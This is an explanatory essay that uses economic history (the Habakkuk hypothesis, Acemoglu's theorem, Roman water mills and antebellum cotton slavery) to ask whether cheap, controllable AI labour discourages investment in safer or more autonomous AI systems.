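# Does Cheap, Controllable AI Labour Slow Investment in Safer or More Autonomous AI?

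## How cheap labour can discourage or encourage new technology

An employer who gets work done for very little has less to gain from a machine that does the same work, and so may never buy one. If no employer would buy the machine, nobody has much reason to design it. Historians have argued over whether cheap labour held back new technology in ancient slave societies, on the cotton plantations of the American South and on farms that relied on migrants who could not change employer. But a large workforce can also make some new technology more worthwhile, because more people can use it.

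Companies now own AI systems that write software, answer customers and carry out research tasks. They pay these systems no wage and can add a worker by running another copy. The question for AI is whether having such labour makes developers less willing to invest in safer systems, or in systems that act more on their own.

*Coerced labour* is work by people who cannot freely quit, such as slaves, serfs and some bound migrants. *Controllable AI labour* is work by AI systems whose owner sets the task, keeps the output and can change or stop the system. The comparison between them is economic. It does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer, and it does not imply that the two are morally alike.

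### The alternatives to cheap labour

In the historical cases, the alternative to cheap labour was a machine, such as a water mill instead of people grinding grain, or a tractor instead of people and mules. With AI, the cheap labour is itself a machine, so a developer chooses among kinds of machine, and any of several kinds could replace the current one.

A *safer alternative* is a design or oversight method meant to lower the risk of harm compared with the agents now sold. An example is a second model that reads each command a coding system is about to run and blocks those likely to destroy data. *Operational autonomy* is how far a system acts without human approval, whoever owns it. A coding system that installs its own changes on a live website has more operational autonomy than one that waits for a programmer to approve each change. This differs from *legal independence*, which is a system's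 freedom to own property, make contracts and refuse work. A translation system with legal independence could keep its fees in its own bank account and turn a client down.

People use the word "autonomous" for both operational autonomy and legal independence, but a system can have one without the other. A driverless taxi chooses its own speed and lane, yet a company owns it, keeps the fares and can scrap it. A hypothetical system could own property but need a human trustee's signature for every payment. So cheap AI labour might slow investment in legal independence but not in operational autonomy, or the reverse.

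Operational autonomy also separates *tool AI*, which gives information or proposals and leaves the action to a person, from an *agent*, which takes actions to complete a task. A map application that suggests a route is a tool, while a driverless taxi is an agent. Developers may prefer agents for reasons that have little to do with the cost of labour, which are debated in a separate literature.

### The Habakkuk hypothesis

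The British economist John Hicks put the basic idea into economic theory in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of labour, capital and land is "itself a spur to invention" (quoted in Daron Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, 2010), and in particular to inventions that economise on whatever has become expensive. He called these inventions "induced" and those that arise for other reasons "autonomous". A reviewer in The Spectator (1933) thought the classification "new and illuminating".

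Thirty years later the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why American industry mechanised faster than British industry in the nineteenth century. American labour was scarce and expensive, partly because workers in the eastern cities could leave to farm on the frontier, so manufacturers had a stronger reason to replace people with machines. The *Habakkuk hypothesis* is the general claim that scarce, costly labour drives firms to invent and install machines, which implies that firms have less reason to do so when labour is plentiful and cheap.

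The claim rests on a break-even rule that a machine is worth using when it saves more in wages than it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshing machine does the work of five labourers and costs $1,000 a year, including repairs, wear and interest on the purchase price.

| Invented example | Wage of $300 a year | Wage of $150 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $1,500 | $750 |
| Yearly cost of the machine | $1,000 | $1,000 |
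| Gain or loss from installing it | +$500 | −$250 |

The machine breaks even at a wage of $200. A farmer who pays $150 would lose money on it, so refusing to buy it need not be a sign of ignorance or hostility to progress.

The rule depends on the cost of buying and running machines as well as on wages, and this causes trouble for Habakkuk's own case. The economic historian Robert Allen (2013) compared American and British prices in *American Exceptionalism as a Problem in Global History*. American wages were higher, but so was the cost of capital. Iron often cost two to three times as much as in Britain, and until about 1880 manufacturers in Philadelphia and New York paid more for energy from coal than their British rivals. Timber was the main exception, at about half the British price. When nearly everything costs more, expensive labour is a much weaker reason to buy machines, and Allen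 concludes that American factories needed tariffs to survive. He still accepts that expensive labour can encourage invention. He dates America's great lead in industrial productivity to the years after 1895 and partly credits mass schooling, which kept children out of the factories and so pushed firms to invent.

### Invention and adoption

*Invention* means creating a new technique, and *adoption* means installing one that already exists. Cheap labour could discourage either. The link between the two is clearest in the case of the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that spun many threads at once. Allen calculated in detail when it would break even. James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, developed the jenny in the 1760s, and British spinners adopted it quickly while French spinners mostly did not.

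Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, asks what the machine was worth to a woman who spun cotton at home. His central case runs as follows:

- She spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and the jenny triples what she can spin in an hour. The same yarn now takes her about 33 days, which saves 67.
- In England a day of spinning earned 6¼ pence, so the saving comes to about 35 shillings a year. Upkeep takes 7 shillings of that, leaving 28.
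- A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings and lasted ten years. Paying 70 shillings to gain 28 a year for ten years is a return of 38% a year.
- In France the machine cost 140 livres and saved about 30 livres of labour a year, less 14 for upkeep. The return was 2.5%.

Other investments at the time returned about 15%. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, but warns that he had to guess the price of a jenny there. The number of jennies in use is consistent with the calculations for England and France. Britain had about 20,000 in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in state-supported factories. Ignorance of the jenny cannot explain the French figure, since the government's inspector of manufactures sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771 and officials then promoted it.

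The French result depends on an assumption, restated in Allen's later reply, *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), that the spinner makes 100 pounds of yarn a year with either method and so uses the machine to work less. If she had kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn at the old rate, she would have earned an extra 90 livres a year, and the jenny would have been highly profitable in France too. French merchants might not have bought that much more yarn without cutting the rate, however. Whether a machine pays therefore depends not only on the wage but also on whether the user wants the same output for less work or more output for the same work.

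A machine is worth inventing only if enough people will buy it to cover the cost of development. Allen estimates that the spinning jenny cost at most about £500 to develop, at a time when a weaver might earn £50 a year. The prospective reward for an inventor is roughly the saving per user times the number of users. The Dutch Republic also had high wages, but it had no cotton industry, and nobody there invented a jenny. Cheap labour can therefore prevent invention by leaving too few buyers, but high wages are not enough to prompt it without a large market. A country can also adopt machines that would not have been worth inventing there, so studies that count machines and studies that count patents measure different things and may disagree.

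### Acemoglu's theorem

The break-even rule covers machines that take over a worker's job, but plenty of technology instead makes workers more productive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a better workshop layout costs a firm $1,000 a year and adds $50 a year to what each worker produces. A firm with 30 workers would produce $1,500 more and should adopt the layout, while a firm with ten would produce only $500 more and should not. In this case, plentiful labour encourages the new technology.

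Acemoglu brings both kinds of case under one result. Write output as Y(L, Z, θ), where L is the amount of labour, Z stands for all other inputs such as land and capital, and θ is the level of technology. A higher θ means more output from the same inputs, but it costs more to create. The *marginal product of labour* is the extra output from one more worker. What matters is how a rise in θ changes it:

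- If a higher θ lowers the marginal product of labour, technology is "strongly labor saving", and scarce labour encourages technological advances.
- If a higher θ raises the marginal product of labour, technology is "strongly labor complementary", and scarce labour discourages them.

Technology is labour-saving when ∂²Y/∂L∂θ is negative and labour-complementing when it is positive. It raises total output in both cases, but it lowers the value of the next worker in the first and raises it in the second. The theorem follows because whoever chooses θ raises it until the gain from one more step equals the cost of that step. When labour becomes scarce, the gain from a labour-saving step rises, so the chooser goes further, while the gain from a labour-complementing step falls, so the chooser stops sooner. The theorem requires that the cost of technology rise more and more steeply and, where θ bundles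 several techniques, that progress in one not reduce the payoff to another.

Acemoglu gives an example of labour-saving technology. Capital and land are fixed at 1, and the part of output that depends on technology is G = 3[θ + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)], where L is labour and a higher θ shifts tasks from labour to capital. Technology costs C = 3θ²/2. Raising θ slightly adds output at a rate of 3(1 − L^(1/3)) and cost at a rate of 3θ, so the chosen level is θ = 1 − L^(1/3). In an invented example of labour-complementing technology, G = 3θL^(1/3) and the cost is the same, so the chosen level is θ = L^(1/3). If labour falls by about half, from 1/64 to 1/125, θ rises from 3/4 to 4/5 in the first example and falls from 1/4 to 1/5 in the second.

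| Chosen level of technology, θ | Labour 1/64 | Labour 1/125 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-saving technology | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Labour-complementing technology | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The same loss of workers speeds up technology in one row and slows it in the other. In Acemoglu's version, the loss comes from a minimum wage, which raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment. Under the example's conditions, a forced wage increase has the same effect as a shortage of workers.

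Acemoglu treats it as an open empirical question whether real-world technology is labour-complementing or labour-saving, with an answer that may differ by period and industry. Standard growth models mostly assume it is labour-complementing, and the most common production function, the Cobb–Douglas, allows only that kind. Models in which machines take over tasks one by one tend to make technology labour-saving. In an economy with several industries, a single labour shortage can speed progress in one and slow it in another. Labour-saving technology does not have to lower wages over time, because each round of mechanisation can add to the knowledge on which later growth in output and pay depends.

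### When more technology is a real gain

A rise in θ does not necessarily raise net output. If competitive firms choose and pay for their own technology, they have already picked the θ that gives the highest net output, G minus C, so a small change in θ hardly affects it. Economists call this the envelope theorem. In the labour-saving example with labour at 1/64, the firms choose θ = 0.75 and net output is 1.594. Raising θ to 0.80 with the same labour reduces net output slightly, to 1.590. A labour shortage would still move the firms to 0.80, but as a way of coping with the loss of workers. Acemoglu applies this point to Habakkuk's comparison, arguing that if the American machines could have raised net output in Britain, competitive British firms would already have installed them.

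The push yields a net gain only if technology starts out too low, and Acemoglu gives two reasons why it might. First, firms may learn from one another for free, so each ignores the benefit to the others and invests too little. Second, a seller with market power may supply the technology. The seller collects only part of the value that users get, so it stops developing the technology too early. If the seller's machines carry half the weight in production, net output in Acemoglu's model is 3G minus C, and the same step from 0.75 to 0.80 raises it from 6.47 to 6.69. Both reasons plausibly apply to AI, where a few companies sell models to many users and research ideas spread quickly between rivals.

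Applied to AI, the theorem predicts that plentiful AI workers will encourage some safer designs and discourage others, depending on whether the design raises or lowers the value of one more AI worker. A checking model that catches destructive commands makes each additional coding agent more useful, so a company with thousands of agents should want it more than a company with ten. A system that only answers questions, and does so well enough that customers need fewer agents, lowers the value of an additional agent, so plentiful agents should make developers less keen on it.

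Safety also differs from threshing because much of the harm from an unsafe system may fall on people who neither sell nor use it. Acemoglu's model of pollution is a closer parallel. In that model, a firm pays for cleaner technology because a tax makes pollution expensive, and a higher tax always leads to more clean technology. The cleaner technology may also raise output, but the model guarantees this only when the tax starts near zero. A developer who bears none of the harm is like an untaxed polluter, and the price of labour does little to change that.

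### Evidence in both directions

Economists have tested the Habakkuk hypothesis with *natural experiments*, outside events that change conditions in some places but not others, which lets researchers compare them. Sweden lost a large part of its population to emigration in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022) use frost shocks and distance to emigration ports to identify places that lost people for reasons unrelated to their inventiveness. Those places later produced more patents, and their farms and factories used more capital. In the working-paper version, summarised by ITIF (2020), 10% more emigration between 1867 and 1900 led to 6% more patenting between 1900 and 1914.

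Evidence from industrialising England provides a sharper test because it separates labour-saving technology from other kinds. *Fighting for Growth* compares places by how easily warships could reach them to recruit. Where the navy took more men, employers adopted more labour-saving machines, and the effect on other technology was weak. This is close to what we would expect from Acemoglu's distinction. Coluccia's doctoral thesis studies the opposite change in labour supply. It finds that in districts where a new law kept would-be emigrants at home, firms adopted less technology and invested less capital.

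Evidence from the United States suggests that cheap labour can also encourage invention. *Immigration and Invention* reports that when Congress cut immigration in the 1920s, inventors in the cities and industries that received fewer low-skilled immigrants applied for fewer patents. The paper's explanation is that inventing can require a large workforce, with a fine division of labour and large-scale production.

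The results on adoption look firmer than those on invention. The English study and Coluccia's both find that more labour meant fewer labour-saving machines. The Swedish and American studies both count patents but find opposite effects. Migration's other effects may explain some of this difference, since emigrants can send home money and ideas, and immigrants buy goods as well as make them. Events that suddenly removed farm workers, such as the Mississippi flood of 1927, allow a closer look at the machines themselves.

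### Why coerced labour is not simply cheap labour

Slaves, unlike most of the workers in these studies, could not quit, but their labour was not an extreme case of a low wage, because buyers paid a high price for it. According to figures collected by the economist Jenny Bourne, a prime field hand in the United States sold for $400 to $600 in 1800 and $1,300 to $1,500 in 1850. Just before the Civil War, the price was as high as $3,000. Buyers bid against one another until the price matched what they expected the enslaved person to produce over a lifetime, minus the cost of upkeep and supervision, with future income discounted at the going interest rate. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* puts the return at 8 to 10% a year, about what other investments paid.

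The break-even rule has to include the price for which an enslaved worker could be sold. Suppose that price is $1,200, interest is 10%, and food, clothing and supervision cost $50 a year. Ignoring ageing and death, the worker costs the owner $170 a year, which is the $50 of upkeep plus the $120 of income given up by not selling. A machine that does the same work is therefore worth buying if it costs less than $170 a year, not $50, even if the owner inherited the worker and paid nothing. Slavery did not in itself give a planter who watched the market a reason to turn down a machine that a wage-paying farmer with the same labour costs would have bought.

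An employer of free workers has to pay roughly what they could earn elsewhere, because otherwise they leave. Southern states used law and force to stop enslaved people from leaving. In rural areas, enslaved people needed a written pass to leave the owner's land, and citizen patrols hunted those without one. Federal statutes of 1793 and 1850 provided for the return of people who had reached the North. Bourne estimates that perhaps 15,000 people escaped in the decade before the war, out of a population of several million. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) fits a model to data from 1860 in which slaveholders force people to supply more labour, keep the proceeds, and put them in whatever occupation yields the owner the most profit. It finds that ease of escape is among the factors correlated with where enslaved people lived and what they earned.

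Blocking exit, then, cuts what workers receive without cutting what they produce. Where owners can sell the workers, the difference is built into the sale price, which an employer pays to buy a worker or forgoes by keeping one. Employers of migrants who are bound to them but cannot be sold face only the low wage, so they have less reason to buy a machine. Coercion may also increase the amount of work done, and whether more labour encourages or discourages new technology depends on the kind of technology, as in Acemoglu's theorem. Slaveholders, unlike employers of free labour, also stood to lose wealth if a machine replaced enslaved workers everywhere, because the price of those workers would have fallen. No single planter could prevent that by refusing to buy the machine, so one would expect slaveholders to have defended this interest more through politics than through their purchases.

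AI systems cannot quit either, but their supply is easier to expand, which matters for the break-even rule. Slave prices stayed high partly because supply was limited, and they rose when the United States banned slave imports. An owner can copy an AI system at will. Unless chips are scarce or the seller has market power, the price of one more AI worker should fall towards the cost of running it, however valuable its work. In this respect, controllable AI labour is more like the cheap labour in Habakkuk's argument than slave labour was.

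## Slavery and machines in Greece and Rome

The Greeks and Romans owned many slaves, and for most of the twentieth century historians thought their technology had made little progress. According to Flohr's *Innovation and Society in the Roman World* (2016), the classicist Hermann Diels argued in 1914 that antiquity had nothing like an industrial revolution because aristocrats had a low opinion of technical achievement and slavery left little incentive to look for alternatives to manual labour. His argument about slavery is the Habakkuk hypothesis applied to slaves.

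### Finley's explanation

The historian Moses Finley gave the argument its standard form in *Technical Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (1965). Finley accepted that ancient people invented things but thought their inventions never raised productivity by much. As evidence, he pointed out that when their populations grew, ancient states sent people away to settle elsewhere or brought in booty and tribute from conquests. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Innovation and Economic Progress in the Ancient World* (2015), he called both "stop-gaps, not solutions" and took them as proof that these economies could not produce significantly more.

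Flohr identifies two main causes in Finley's account: cheap slave labour was easy to get, and rich people did not think in terms of getting the highest return on an investment. The first is a matter of price, as in the break-even rule, but Finley thought slavery also affected people's attitudes. He cited Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831 and noted a Louisville merchant's complaint that slavery "deprives us of the energy and spirit of enterprise" found in the free states. Finley urged caution in making comparisons with America, but he judged this one "valid and necessary".

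If price was the obstacle, owners would have bought machines wherever they were profitable, but if attitude was the obstacle, they would have neglected even profitable machines, and more expensive slaves would not have changed much. Jon Elster, reviewing three of Finley's books in the London Review of Books, reads him as blaming the mentality of slave owners, more than the presence of slaves, for holding the economy back. A line from Finley's later work, quoted by Mokyr in *Classical Antiquity*, supports this reading. Finley wrote that "other values held stage" as long as people could keep up an acceptable style of life.

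Elster also points out an inconsistency in Finley's argument. In a later essay, Finley asked what scope there was for technological growth before there were machines driven by something other than human or animal muscle. In the next sentence he mentioned the water mill, which the ancients had, and said that it "received little application". Archaeologists have since found a good deal of evidence that it was used more than Finley claimed.

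### Aristotle's shuttle and Vespasian's columns

Aristotle's *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, contains one of two ancient passages often cited in this debate. Aristotle imagined a shuttle that wove by itself and a plectrum that played the harp. In such a world, he wrote, "managers would not need subordinates and masters would not need slaves" (as translated in *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*). The remark is part of a defence of slavery. A ship's steersman relies on a rudder, which Aristotle calls a tool without a soul, and on a lookout, whom he calls a tool with one. Because some jobs need judgement that soulless tools lack, Aristotle concludes that someone must serve as a tool with a soul.

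Aristotle saw slaves and self-moving tools as substitutes, but he was describing how machines would reduce the demand for slaves. The Habakkuk hypothesis needs the reverse, that having slaves reduced the demand for machines, and he does not mention anyone who turned a machine down. *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?* argues that slavery helped Athenians imagine robots by giving them a model of what a robot might do. The essay still agrees with Finley about what people built, and concludes that a slave economy will never invent a technology that overthrows it.

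The other passage, from the Roman biographer Suetonius, does describe a refusal. An engineer offered to haul large columns up to the Capitol at small expense. The emperor Vespasian, who ruled from AD 69 to 79, rewarded him well for the idea but declined to use it, saying that he had to be allowed to "feed the plebs" (translated by Wilson, 2002, in *Machines, Power and the Ancient Economy*).

The plebs were the ordinary citizens of Rome, and owners had to feed their slaves whether or not there were columns to move, so the people whose work Vespasian wanted to protect were probably free and worked for pay. The engineer also promised that the method would be cheap, so by the break-even rule Vespasian should have accepted it. He gave up a saving to keep people employed, a political choice that a private builder would have had less reason to make. The story is therefore poor evidence that slavery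 discouraged machines. Suetonius also does not say how the device worked or whether anyone had tried it.

Finley took the refusal as a sign that Romans were indifferent to invention. Flohr replies that the story was worth telling only because the refusal was surprising, and that the engineer was rewarded anyway. Flohr reads another anecdote in the same way. An inventor showed the emperor Tiberius an unbreakable glass, and Tiberius had him executed for fear that it would lower the price of gold, silver and copper. The inventor must have expected a reward to approach the emperor at all, and Tiberius evidently thought that an invention could upset the economy. If the story is true, it shows a ruler protecting the value of existing wealth, but that wealth was in metal and unrelated to labour.

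### Water mills and mines

Kevin Greene answered Finley at length 35 years later in the same journal, in *Technological innovation and economic progress in the ancient world* (2000). His main complaint was that historians had relied on ancient authors, who wrote little about everyday techniques, and that Finley did not know about much of what archaeologists had dug up. Greene also objected to judging Greece and Rome by their failure to industrialise. The alternative, as Flohr summarises it, is to see this as the period when the European Iron Age matured. Iron became common, farms became more productive and builders could put up much larger structures.

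Wilson's article is more directly relevant to labour because it focuses on devices that replaced human muscle with other sources of power. Wilson argues that people were using water power widely, and for several purposes, by the first century AD. The sites stretch from northern Britain to Tunisia and the upper Tigris. Many earlier historians had thought water mills were rare before the Middle Ages.

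| Place | Date | Remains or record |
|---|---|---|
| Avenches, Switzerland | First century AD | Water mill |
| Barbegal, near Arles in France | Second century AD | Flour mill with 16 water wheels |
| Hadrian's Wall, Britain | AD 122 or later | Mills near army forts |
| Janiculum hill, Rome | In use by AD 402 | Group of mills supplied by an aqueduct |
| Três Minas, Portugal | First and second centuries AD | Hundreds of stones from ore-crushing machines |

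Barbegal was exceptionally large. Wilson cites an output of 20 kg an hour for a similar mill on the Danish island of Fyn. At that rate, Barbegal's 16 wheels would have ground 7.7 tonnes of grain a day if they ran day and night. Rome came to depend on the mills of the Janiculum. In 402, the poet Prudentius asked rhetorically which mill on the hill stood silent, to show how well fed the city was.

In mining, the Romans used water to move earth and possibly to crush rock. At gold mines in north-west Spain and at Dolaucothi in Wales, they built aqueducts to bring water to the workings. They released a large quantity at once to strip off the soil above the ore, a technique called hushing, then used a steady stream to break up and sort the gravel. At Las Médulas in Spain, they used enough water to make whole hillsides collapse. The evidence for mechanical crushing is less direct, because the machines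 have not survived. Crushing stones at Três Minas are worn regularly, as if a mechanical hammer had struck the same spots repeatedly, while anvils from a site where people crushed ore by hand are worn irregularly. Chemists have found lead in Greenland ice dating from 600 BC to AD 300 and matched it to Spanish mines, which gives an indication of the scale of mining.

Other mining machinery made workers more useful instead of replacing them. *Innovation and invention* (Flohr, 2021) describes water-lifting wheels at Rio Tinto in Spain that let miners dig below the water table. People had to turn the wheels by treading on them. In Acemoglu's terms, such a wheel is labour-complementing, because a mine that would otherwise flood has no use for more miners. Having plenty of slaves therefore gave a mine owner more reason to install one.

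The water mill is closer to a labour-saving machine. Antipater of Thessalonica, a Greek poet of around the end of the first century BC, told the women who ground grain by hand to sleep late, because the goddess Demeter had ordered the water nymphs to do their work. But water mills do not clearly show whether slave owners would replace slaves with machines. Horses and mules turned many of the flour mills in early imperial Italy, so a water wheel may often have replaced an animal.

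Most specialists now side with Greene and Wilson. Kolb (2015), in *Epigraphy as a Source on Ancient Technology*, calls the stagnation thesis outdated, and Flohr finds that few scholars still defend it. The historian Walter Scheidel is more sceptical, arguing that the Romans mostly adopted and spread techniques from the Greek-speaking East, and that this was not enough for lasting growth in output per person. His objection concerns invention, whereas the mills and mines are mainly evidence of adoption. But the Roman period also produced inventions. Glassblowing, discovered in the Levant in the first century BC, replaced slow work with moulds. Within about a century, glass vessels were cheap enough for households of every class in Pompeii.

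The work that changed least offers a better argument for Finley. Farming employed most people, and Flohr finds that new methods there mainly involved organisation and scale, such as larger estates and central presses for oil and wine. Spinning and weaving stayed much the same throughout antiquity, and productivity stayed low. A machine could have saved the most labour in these activities. Cheap slaves might explain why nobody built one, but free households also farmed and spun by hand, even though they had no slaves to do the work instead.

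### Slaves who improved techniques

Finley and his critics ask whether owners wanted machines, while Rihll (2008), in *Slavery and Technology in Pre-Industrial Contexts*, asks what the slaves themselves contributed. In manufacturing and services, slaves often did work that needed skill or care. Force works poorly for such tasks because a supervisor cannot easily tell careful work from careless work. Rihll argues that owners relied mainly on rewards and persuasion, and that the prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to become more productive.

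Slavery also spread knowledge. Free people in most ancient societies seldom moved far, while the slave trade took people with different skills across borders and language barriers and concentrated them in large cities and royal courts. Rihll concludes that slavery was perhaps the main agent of technology transfer and innovation in these societies. Finley could still be right about the owners, since a workshop can improve its methods while its owner takes no interest.

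The incentive worked only if slaves believed the promise of freedom, which a master could legally revoke. Finley thought that masters usually had to honour such promises, because slaves would otherwise stop working for them. But Elster points out that although slave owners as a group gained from a reputation for keeping their word, a master with only a few slaves could break a promise and leave other owners to suffer the consequences. The incentive was therefore probably strongest in large households and workshops, and did little to motivate slaves in mines and fields, whose work owners could supervise more easily and drive by punishment.

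Rihll's argument is relevant to AI because Rihll sees coerced workers as possible inventors, whereas in the Habakkuk hypothesis they are only an alternative to invention. The incentive Rihll describes does not apply to AI, since a developer can train an AI system to look for better techniques without promising it anything.

### What the evidence can settle

Romans built water mills across an empire with many slaves, so slavery did not prevent people from adopting labour-saving machines. It may still have delayed their adoption or reduced the number of machines in use. To test this, economists would need records like those they have for nineteenth-century Sweden, but Rome had no patents and left no continuous series of wages.

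We cannot do even one break-even calculation like Allen's for the spinning jenny. In AD 301 the emperor Diocletian capped the price of millstones at 250 denarii for a hand mill, 1,250 for a donkey mill, 1,500 for a horse mill and 2,000 for a water mill. Wilson notes that these prices cover only the stones. A water mill also needed a wheel, a building and usually a channel, which could easily have cost more than the stones.

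*Roman technological progress in comparative context* (Terpstra 2020) compares Rome with medieval Europe and imperial China. Older historians thought medieval Europe far more inventive than Rome, partly because they credited it with the spread of the water mill, but Wilson's evidence narrows that gap. Medieval Europe also had coerced labour. Many peasants were serfs, and some lords made them bring their grain to the lord's mill and pay for the grinding, so coercion helped make the mill profitable. In imperial China, peasants did most of the farming and slaves did relatively little. But China also differed from Rome in its crops, government and population size, so a difference in technology could have many causes.

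An ancient economy of similar size without slaves would make a better comparison, but none is known. Starr (1958), in *An Overdose of Slavery*, observes that slavery appeared virtually everywhere that village societies developed into civilisations. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made a related point about the Industrial Revolution in 1978. As an article in Reaction explains, history cannot be rerun, so nobody can measure precisely how much any single factor separated eighteenth-century England from Qing China or ancient Rome. Comparing regions within the Roman Empire would avoid some of these difficulties, but historians would need to know what share of each region's workers were slaves and how many of its mills have disappeared.

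## Cotton slavery in the American South before and after 1865

Historians of the American South have kinds of records that historians of Rome lack: county-by-county census counts of enslaved people, patent office files, and many planters' daily notes of how many pounds of cotton each person picked. They have used these records to test an old claim that slavery blocked technical progress in the South.

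Between 1800 and 1860 American cotton output rose sixtyfold and output per worker in cotton rose about fourfold, but the South's record on machinery seems at first to support the claim. The last famous invention in cotton growing before the Civil War was Eli Whitney's saw gin of 1793, which pulls the fibre off the seeds. Southerners took out few patents, and every attempt to build a cotton-picking machine failed. In 1967 the historian Eugene Genovese noted that the South had no machine to match the North's grain reaper and concluded that it was stagnating. Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, object that scholars such as Genovese equated progress with machinery.

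### Better seed

The planters' most important new technology was seed. In 1806 Walter Burling, a Mississippi planter, brought home unusually good cotton seed from Mexico City. It grew poorly at first, so his neighbours crossed it with local types and kept seed from the best plants for many generations. The new cotton had large bolls (the pods that hold the fibre), and the fibre hung out where a picker could easily grasp it. It also ripened earlier and resisted a disease that was destroying up to half the crop in some districts.

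Cotton breeding became a business. Henry Vick of Vicksburg sent his most able slaves to pick only the finest bolls from the best plants, then ginned that cotton separately and sowed its seed in isolated fields. Ordinary seed sold for about 25 cents a bushel, while the Banana variety first sold for $100. Breeders had no patent protection, so patent counts leave out their work.

Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, measured the effect on picking using records from 142 plantations. The records cover 509 crop-years (one plantation for one season) and contain 704,800 daily entries for 6,200 enslaved people. For upland cotton, the main type, the estimated average amount picked per person rose from 28 pounds a day in 1801 to 114 pounds in 1862. In the last years of slavery, three-quarters of the plantations had a higher average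 than the best plantation before 1820. The increase was about fourfold, or about threefold after adjusting for crew size, season, the pickers' sex and region.

Seed was one of several possible causes of the rise in picking rates. Planters also moved west to richer land, where picking rates rose faster. People picked cotton individually, and crew size made no difference when Olmstead and Rhode compared each plantation only with itself over time. This counts against Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's argument that large plantations owed their efficiency to gangs that worked at the pace of an assembly line.

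| Pounds picked per person per day (estimated) | 1811 | 1840 | 1862 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old South (Georgia, the Carolinas, Virginia) | 39 | 61 | 84 |
| New South (states further west) | 42 | 111 | 125 |

Better land cannot be the whole explanation, because picking rates rose by 1.9% a year even on the same plantations. The effects of better land and new seed are also hard to separate, because breeders developed most of the new varieties in the Mississippi Valley, where the seed grew best. Olmstead and Rhode attribute about half of the growth in output per worker, as opposed to picking rates, to the move west.

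A few plantations offer closer comparisons. On the Oakland plantation in Louisiana, people picked about 71 pounds a day in the 1810s, when the owner planted an older variety, and about 147 pounds on ten recorded days in 1839 and 1840. On the nearby Stirling plantation, people picked a new variety called Mastodon on four of the 86 picking days in 1847, and they picked 32% more on those days, after an adjustment for the date. Four days is a small sample, but the owner, workers and season were the same, so the new variety probably caused the difference.

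### Seed or the whip

The historian Edward Baptist accepts that picking rates rose but gives a different reason. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), he describes overseers who set each picker a daily quota, whipped anyone who fell short and then raised the quota. In *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015), a reply to critics published by The Junto, he allows that better seed was part of the cause but calls torture the "ultimate cause". He relies on the testimony of survivors of slavery and complains that his critics dismiss it as anecdote.

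Both sides agree that planters used violence to make people pick, but they disagree about what changed. Olmstead and Rhode quote an Alabama planter who threatened in 1834 to whip women who picked less than 100 pounds. They also quote a Mississippi doctor's account of the evening weighing, when the overseer gave ten to fifty lashes to anyone who had picked less than their usual amount without a good excuse. Planters whipped people in 1801 too, so violence can explain a large rise in picking only if it became much harsher or much more effective.

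Olmstead and Rhode found that picking rates for Sea Island cotton, a long-fibred coastal type bred for fine fibre, barely changed before the war. If planters had become better at driving people, picking rates should have risen for every kind of cotton, so this finding counts against Baptist. It is not decisive, because the Sea Island records come from only 12 plantations, and planters there may have wanted careful picking more than fast picking.

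Oakland also has a very small record from after slavery. On two days in October 1866, 20 freed men and women picked an average of 157 pounds each, more than twice the 74 pounds that enslaved people on the same plantation had averaged in the Octobers of the 1810s.

Other arguments against Baptist are weaker. The pseudonymous blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, points out that average picking rates increasingly varied between plantations, and doubts that many planters used the same scientific system of driving slaves. But planters could have differed in cruelty as well as in seed and soil. Pseudoerasmus's comparison with the Caribbean is stronger, because sugar planters there ran very harsh gangs, yet output per worker seems to have grown little or not at all before 1800. According to an article excerpted by the history site Bunk, Olmstead and Rhode also reply that the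 weights rose and fell with the picking season instead of following a quota, but an overseer could have adjusted the quota to the season.

In *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), Olmstead and Rhode extend their criticism of Baptist to two other historians, Sven Beckert and Walter Johnson, and accuse all three of mishandling evidence. On the narrow question of why picking rates rose, the evidence in the account books favours improved seed as the explanation.

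Violence may still explain who benefited from better seed. Allen's French spinner could use a jenny either to make more yarn or to work fewer days. When better seed made cotton easier to pick, an enslaved picker had no such choice, because the overseer expected a heavier basket. Coercion let the planter take the whole gain as extra cotton.

### Why there was no picking machine

Picking limited how much cotton a plantation could grow. Early in the century, a person could plant and tend about twice as much cotton as they could pick. The new seed produced cotton that was easier to pick, so each additional worker brought in a larger harvest. Because the seed complemented labour in this way, Acemoglu's theorem implies that slavery should have encouraged it.

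This depended on having spare land. On a fixed number of acres, cotton that people could pick four times as fast would have needed fewer pickers. Planters could expand west, and they planted more. Slave prices are consistent with this account. The real price of a prime-age enslaved man rose by about 1.9% a year from 1804 to 1860, although the real price of cotton fell. If the new seed had reduced the need for workers, slave prices would probably have fallen too.

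A picking machine would have lowered the value of an additional picker, so the theorem predicts that slavery would have discouraged its development. The evidence cannot confirm this, because planters had no working machine to refuse. Picking was also hard to mechanise, because cotton bolls open from late August into December and a picker has to pull the fibre from between thorny husks. Most Southern farms still picked by hand well into the twentieth century, so slavery was not the only obstacle.

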